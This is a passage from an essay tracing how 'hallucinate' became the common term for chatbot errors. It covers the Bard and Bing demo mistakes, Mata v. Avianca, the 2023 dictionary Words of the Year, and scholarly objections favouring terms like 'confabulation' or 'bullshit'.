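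Not everyone found the explanation sufficient. The headline of Small's Entrepreneur article, *Google Exec Warns of AI Chatbot 'Hallucinations.'*, continued with the question "What Is That Supposed to Mean?" Its opening line described chatbots as entering a "dreamlike, zoned-out state". Small was using the everyday meaning of the word, whereas Raghavan had used it to mean a convincing but made-up answer.

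### Bing's invented numbers

Microsoft's 7 February presentation also contained errors, and almost a week passed before anyone pointed them out. Fortune (2023) reported that Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, had asked Bing on stage for the "key takeaways" from the clothing company Gap's latest financial results. Bing gave Gap's operating margin, the share of sales left after running costs, as 5.9%. According to a report excerpted by Slashdot, the real figure was 4.6%, and 5.9% did not appear in the results. Bing also made mistakes about Lululemon, the company it compared with Gap.

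Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, described Bing's errors in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted*, published on dkb.blog on Monday 13 February 2023. He complained that everyone had noticed Bard's wrong answer while Bing's were worse. Kelly wrote for CNN that Bing had also "made up information" about vacuum cleaners. CNBC's story, which the South West Times ran in Australia as *Microsoft's Bing AI made several factual errors in last week's launch demo*, likewise said that some of Bing's financial figures appeared to be made up.

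The Gap figure is a clearer case of hallucination than Bard's sentence, because Bing was summarizing a document and gave a different number from the one in it. The error was also much harder to spot, since few people watching a presentation know a clothing company's operating margin, whereas an astronomer could correct Bard from memory. Microsoft avoided technical language in its warnings. It told users in one that "surprises and mistakes are possible", and in another that Bing would sometimes "misrepresent the information it finds".

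### GPT-4 and a television interview

OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the models behind the first ChatGPT, on 14 March. Unlike ChatGPT's launch post, the GPT-4 technical report used the word "hallucination" repeatedly, at first in quotation marks, and listed it among the model's main limitations. An accompanying safety document defined it as producing content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". It distinguished "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model told to use only a given text adds information that isn't in it, from "open-domain" ones, which are false statements about the world. Bing's error about an operating margin resembles the first kind, while Bard's telescope error belongs with the second unless Bard was working from a supplied text.

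The report also included test results. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest version of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, which used questions designed to make models answer wrongly. The launch post gave the improvement as 40%. If both figures describe the same average, GPT-3.5 got a little under half of the questions right and GPT-4 about two-thirds. The figures are a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary use, where most questions are easier, and much stronger models have long since replaced both. OpenAI warned at the time that hallucinations could become more dangerous as models became more truthful, because users would trust them more and check less.

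Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain a week later, on 21 March. In a memo to staff, Pichai wrote, "Things will go wrong." A spokesperson told Prakash that Bard could give "inaccurate or inappropriate information" (*Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*, 2023). Some employees who had tested Bard were blunter, and one called it "a pathological liar", according to a Bloomberg report in the AI Incident Database's collection.

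Pichai addressed the technical term the following month. On 16 April, the American television programme 60 Minutes showed Bard answering a question about inflation with a list of economics books that did not exist. One was *The Inflation Wars: A Modern History*, which Bard attributed to Peter Temin, a real economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The presenter, Scott Pelley, called this "error with confidence" and said the industry's word for it was hallucination. Journalists in December had attributed the word to scientists. Pichai replied that all models had the problem and nobody in the field had yet solved it. Fortune's report the next day put the word in quotation marks and also called the invented book "an interesting lie".

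### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known invented references of the year appeared in a federal court case in New York. Roberto Mata was suing the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart. On 1 March, his lawyers filed a brief citing several earlier decisions that Avianca's lawyers could not find. Steven Schwartz had done the research using ChatGPT. He had also asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered that it was. This check was worthless because the same process produced both answers. Schwartz told the court that he had been unaware that ChatGPT's content could be false.

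The judge, P. Kevin Castel, wrote on 4 May that six of the cases appeared to be "bogus judicial decisions with bogus quotes". On 22 June, he fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. His ruling described "non-existent judicial opinions" and "fake" quotations. The decisions were entirely made up, so they were hallucinations on even the narrowest definition, but Castel had good reason to use plainer words. He was punishing the lawyers for standing by the decisions after the court had questioned them, so what mattered was that the decisions did not exist. The case also shows that warnings about chatbots had reached some people and not others. Pichai had discussed hallucination on television in April, and OpenAI had warned of incorrect answers since the day ChatGPT opened, but a practising lawyer still told the court he had not known that its answers could be false.

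### Whether the word still needed explaining

A technology site can stop explaining a word long before a newspaper does. Engadget, for example, had used "hallucinate" without a definition in 2021. Following one publication is therefore a fairer test of when the explanations became unnecessary than comparing several. Fortune wrote about Google's chatbot repeatedly between February and July 2023. In February, Prakash put "hallucination" in quotation marks and used Raghavan's explanation of it. Fortune still used the quotation marks in April, and on 28 July, Prakash (2023), in *Google U.K. boss says you can't trust its chatbot Bard*, again used them and explained the word. CNBC also explained it to readers in May.

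Three articles in one business magazine are a small sample, and a magazine may keep putting a word in quotation marks after its readers know it. Still, the articles give no sign that "hallucinate" had become an ordinary word for those readers by the summer. The change in who used the word is clearer. Before February, reporters had mostly picked it up from researchers, but by April they were also hearing it from the executives whose products had the fault.

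## How dictionaries recorded the word, how far it had spread and who objected

The Cambridge Dictionary named "hallucinate" its Word of the Year on 15 November 2023, and Dictionary.com chose the same word on 12 December. Both had added the AI sense only that year. The choices show that lexicographers thought the word important, but they are weak evidence of how many people knew it. Fortune had still been explaining it to readers in July. Critics had been objecting to it since at least April.

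### Two Words of the Year

In its November announcement, Cambridge cited the fictitious cases in Mata v. Avianca and Bard's error about the Webb telescope as examples of harm that hallucinations had already done (University of Cambridge (2023)). The judge had earlier called the cases "bogus", and most reporters had called Bard's sentence an error or a mistake.

Wendalyn Nichols, the dictionary's publishing manager, said the word was a reminder that people still need to think critically when they use these tools. Nichols added that the more original people ask AIs to be, "the likelier they are to go astray". That is only partly right, since chatbots also get questions wrong that require no originality, such as when someone's birthday is.

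Grant Barrett, Dictionary.com's head of lexicography, told CNN that "hallucinate" captured a sense that AI "wasn't exactly what we as a culture wanted it to be" (republished by the American television station KTVZ, 2023). Dictionary.com's editors compared the word to "spam" and "virus", older words that came to name computer problems. CBS News' *Why dictionary.com's word of the year is "hallucinate"* (2023) quotes them calling their choice a "confident projection" that AI would be among the most consequential developments of our lifetime.

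Other dictionaries chose different words. Collins picked "AI", according to the Philippine news site VERA Files, and Oxford picked "rizz", slang for charm. Merriam-Webster picked "authentic" (*Word of the Year 2023*, 2023), partly because AI had made it harder to tell real from fake. Its list of other words that had stood out in its data that year included "deepfake" and "dystopian" but not "hallucinate".

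### One invented hotel, two definitions

According to Cambridge's new entry, an AI that hallucinates "produces false information". Dictionary.com's definition also requires that the false information be "contrary to the intent of the user" and that the program present it "as if true and factual".

A chatbot asked for a ghost story set in Leeds might invent a hotel for the ghost to haunt. Because the hotel does not exist, a literal reader of Cambridge's entry could call this a hallucination, although few people would describe a ghost story as "information". Dictionary.com's definition excludes it, both because the user wanted something invented and because the story does not present the hotel as real. Both definitions apply if a traveller asks where to stay in Leeds and the chatbot recommends the same hotel.

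Dictionary.com's condition about intent also excludes a fake news report that a user requests to fool other people. That seems sensible, since the program did what the user asked. The condition works less well when someone is testing a chatbot. Kubacka made up a physical phenomenon to see whether ChatGPT would describe it as real, and it is debatable whether the answer was contrary to Kubacka's intent.

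The Hill's *Dictionary.com chooses 'hallucinate' as 2023's Word of the Year* (2023) gives a slightly different wording, in which only "a machine learning program" can hallucinate. Read strictly, this would exclude FRUMP, the program that Tait described in 1982 as hallucinating, because FRUMP did not learn from data.

Both dictionaries recorded the looser, public sense of the word. Their definitions require the output to be false and don't mention a source document. Under them, a chatbot that guesses a birthday correctly has not hallucinated, even though it guessed in the same way as when it gets one wrong. A program that adds a true but unsupported fact to a summary has not hallucinated either, though some researchers would say it had.

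Some academic definitions are looser still. *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce*, a study of shopping chatbots, defines hallucination to include output that "deviates from user expectations". Under that definition, a correct answer could count as a hallucination if, for example, a customer expected a refund and the chatbot said it was impossible.

### What the 46% and the 85% measure

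Dictionary.com reported that lookups of "hallucinate" had risen 46% in a year and its use in digital media 85%. Smithsonian Magazine's *'Hallucinate' Is Dictionary.com's Word of the Year for 2023* (2023) cited the second figure as a sign that use had "skyrocketed". But both figures count every sense of the word, including hallucinating from drugs or fever, and Dictionary.com did not publish the underlying totals.

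An 85% rise means that publications used "hallucinate" 185 times in 2023 for every 100 times in 2022. If nobody used the AI sense in 2022 and the older senses stayed at 100, the AI sense accounted for 85 of the 185 uses in 2023, or 46%, which matches the rise in lookups only by coincidence. If 10 of the 100 uses in 2022 were already about AI, the share in 2023 rises to 95 out of 185, or 51%. If the older senses had instead grown from 100 to 120, it falls to 65 out of 185, or 35%. The AI sense could therefore have made up anything from a large minority to a small majority of uses in 2023.

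News coverage of AI also grew that year, so the word would have become more common even if journalists writing about AI had been no more likely to use it. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after it. Attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch.

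If 10 of the 100 uses in 2022 were about AI, the AI sense grew 9.5-fold, from 10 to 95, which is no faster than the coverage of AI itself grew. If only 2 were, it grew more than fortyfold, from 2 to 87, so the word became much more common within AI coverage too. The second case is more likely, because general news organizations were only beginning to explain the term in December 2022. The comparison is rough because Ryazanov and colleagues compared half-years rather than calendar years, left out subscription sites such as the New York Times, and did not count the word "hallucinate".

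People mostly look up words they are unsure of, so a rise in lookups suggests that more people were meeting "hallucinate" in a sense that was not yet familiar to them. The rise was not extraordinary. Lookups of AI-related words such as "chatbot" rose by more, 62% on average, though "hallucinate" was an established word and may have started from a higher number. Lookups of "wokeism" rose 2,300%. Lookup figures also don't measure how many people understood the word.

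The best evidence from scholarship is the review by Maleki and colleagues, who searched 14 databases for papers published between January 2013 and 1 October 2023. They found 3,753 records, of which 333 defined AI hallucination or took a definition from another paper. Researchers in medicine and other fields had rarely defined the word before ChatGPT's launch but began to do so afterwards, often in terms of ChatGPT.

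The larger number is weaker evidence of the word's spread. The databases overlap, so it probably counts some papers more than once, and a search for "artificial intelligence" and "hallucination" also finds psychiatric studies that use AI to help patients. Google Scholar alone returned 17,000 results, too many to read, so Maleki and colleagues narrowed that search to exact phrases and kept 89. They found no agreed definition, with descriptions of the output ranging from factually incorrect to fictional to nonsensical.

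### Perception, confabulation and bullshit

In April 2023, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu argued in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (2023) that the word rests on a bad analogy. A hallucination, they wrote, is a false perception that can lead to false beliefs, as when someone hears voices and concludes that a higher power is speaking. A language model has no sense impressions to be wrong about, and no beliefs in the usual sense. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, concede part of this, writing that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience" even though they use "hallucinate" in their title.

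Bergstrom and Ogbunu thought "confabulation" was closer than "hallucination". A person who confabulates invents a memory to fill a gap without knowing it, much as a model produces something plausible when its training text doesn't cover a subject. But doctors use both words for malfunctions, whereas a chatbot that gives the population of Mars as 2.5 billion is producing a plausible reply, as its makers designed it to.

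They therefore preferred "bullshit", as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it. A liar knows the truth and leads people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. Not caring seems to require a mind that could care, so "bullshit" seems to treat the system as human just as much as "hallucination" does. Bergstrom and Ogbunu reply that the intent can belong to the designers, who build a system to impress or persuade people without taking care that its output is true.

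That reply depends on how the companies behave, and the evidence is mixed. Developers judge their models by tests that reward guessing, which supports Bergstrom and Ogbunu. But OpenAI worked to reduce false answers in GPT-4 and measured the results, so the claim that designers took no care is too strong.

A group of philosophers made a more general case for "bullshit" in a 2024 journal paper and in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They argue that ChatGPT never tries to represent the world, so it is bullshitting "even when it says true things". The word describes ChatGPT's method well, but it is useless for counting errors because it also covers true statements. If 20 of a chatbot's 100 references do not exist, calling those 20 "hallucinations" separates them from the other 80, which are also bullshit under this definition.

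Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucinate", "confabulate" and "bullshit", arguing that none of these "mental metaphors" helps people understand why chatbots get facts wrong. According to Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) pointed out that "bullshit" is human-like language too, but defended such metaphors and considered "hallucinate" and "confabulate" better ones. Osler suggests in a footnote that different metaphors bring out different features, so there may be no single right one.

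"Confabulation" had supporters in medicine but never displaced "hallucination". Two weeks before Cambridge's announcement, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that a more precise metaphor could improve understanding among researchers and the public. The Cambridge Dictionary (2023) treated the two words as synonyms in a blog post about its choice.

Some researchers have since given "confabulation" a narrower meaning. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* describes one proposal to reserve the word for output that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes when someone repeats the same question. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would be confabulations in this sense. If it had answered 3 July every time, the error would have been systematic. The distinction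 is useful because repeating a question can expose confabulations but not systematic errors.

### Patients and makers

Psychiatrists also objected to the term. Søren Østergaard, a professor of clinical medicine, and Kristoffer Nielbo, who directs Aarhus University's Center for Humanities Computing, argued in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in 2023 that it was imprecise and potentially stigmatizing. It takes a symptom that many people associate with schizophrenia and makes it a byword for unreliable machines. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, also wanted to avoid stigma and proposed "AI misinformation" instead. The worry about stigma is reasonable, but it is a prediction about how readers will react, and testing it would require a study of readers.

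The proposed replacements also have problems. Østergaard and Nielbo asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for suggestions and recommended more specific labels such as "non sequitur" and "hasty generalization", according to Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*. These describe faulty reasoning, but a chatbot that invents a birthday has not reasoned from anything. "AI misinformation" could equally mean false claims that people spread about AI. Maleki and colleagues note that "confabulation" and "delusion" are also connected with mental illness. One of the terms they favour is "fabrication", which avoids that connection and fits invented references well but Bard's garbled sentence less well.

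Cambridge's own announcement included the complaint that "hallucinate" makes software sound human. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, said the verb implies "an agent experiencing a disconnect from reality" and treats the AI, rather than its user, as the one hallucinating. He thought this showed a readiness to describe machines in human terms rather than a widespread belief that AI is sentient. He expected people to borrow more psychological vocabulary for AI.

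Critics think this readiness suits the companies that sell AI. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, list "hallucinating" among the words that sellers use to make their systems seem human. They argue that such language invites misplaced trust and draws attention away from the people responsible for bad output. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, want people to describe these systems consistently as products, because describing them in human terms helps large technology companies control the debate about regulation.

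Bender and Inie trace the problem to a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. He wrote that a programmer who names the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND" assumes what they have yet to show, and he recommended a meaningless label such as "G0034". Bender and Inie recommend saying what people use a system to do. They also reject saying that AI "makes up" facts or makes "mistakes", plain wording that many reporters chose over "hallucinate" in 2022 and 2023.

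It is less clear that human-like wording makes people trust a system more. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Inie, based on responses from the public, which found that it does not necessarily. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) write in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that verbs such as "say" can encourage readers to see a chatbot as an intentional speaker, but that the grammar may strengthen this impression rather than cause it. If so, "ChatGPT fabricates" has much the same drawback as "ChatGPT hallucinates".

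In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) give the most developed account of how the word might benefit companies. They coined the term "glosslighting" for using a familiar word in a narrow technical sense while benefiting from its everyday associations. "Hallucination" suggests a mind that has briefly lost touch with reality, but speakers can tell anyone who objects that it is only a technical term for a statistical error. LaCroix and colleagues call the practice strategic because its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, but they do not claim that speakers always intend those effects.

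Facebook's post about BlenderBot 2 is a possible example, since the company presented factual errors to the public as hallucinations. But it also used the word to criticize earlier chatbots and to warn of harm. Microsoft's warning about "surprises and mistakes" played down Bing's errors more effectively without any psychological vocabulary. LaCroix and colleagues' evidence of the word's spread includes a headline that AI's "Hallucinations Are Getting Worse". The word can make an error sound like something that happened to the machine, but people have also used it to criticize the makers.

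### The word in 2025 and 2026

Dictionary.com's editors listed several of these objections in their 2023 announcement. They replied that it can be hard for simple alternatives to catch on once a word as evocative as "hallucinate" has taken hold. So far, they have been right. Osler calls the term controversial but uses it because it has "already taken root". Osler also applies it to people, who can "hallucinate with AI" when a chatbot confirms and elaborates their false beliefs.

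Bender and Inie reply that people learn their habits of speech from one another, so persistent use can make an odd new phrase normal. To help bring this about, they wrote a guide to talking about AI without making it sound human, which the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 published on 25 June 2026. Glessmer (2026), a university teacher, cited a related paper that Bender and Inie wrote with P. Zukerman in a blog post about teaching, and resolved to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools" as a reminder that companies sell them for profit.

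Researchers still use "hallucination" but have broadened its meaning. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) reports that, for language models, the word now mainly means "fabricated, unverifiable, or incorrect textual outputs". "Unverifiable" goes beyond both dictionaries' definitions, because a statement that nobody can check may still be true. Osler's examples include a 2025 case in which lawyers for the AI company Anthropic used its chatbot, Claude, to format legal citations, and Claude introduced errors into them.

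In medicine, the word now covers several kinds of failure. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of research, applies it to invented citations, unsupported diagnoses and answers that do not fit the patient. It cites one study that linked more than 64% of the hallucinations it identified to limits in reasoning rather than missing knowledge, though the review warns that this figure comes from a single test dataset. People would not normally say that a doctor who had all the facts but drew the wrong conclusion had hallucinated. Psychiatric vocabulary also remains in use. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, published in June 2026, calls the resemblance between models' errors and patients' symptoms superficial, but argues that comparing them could help researchers understand both.
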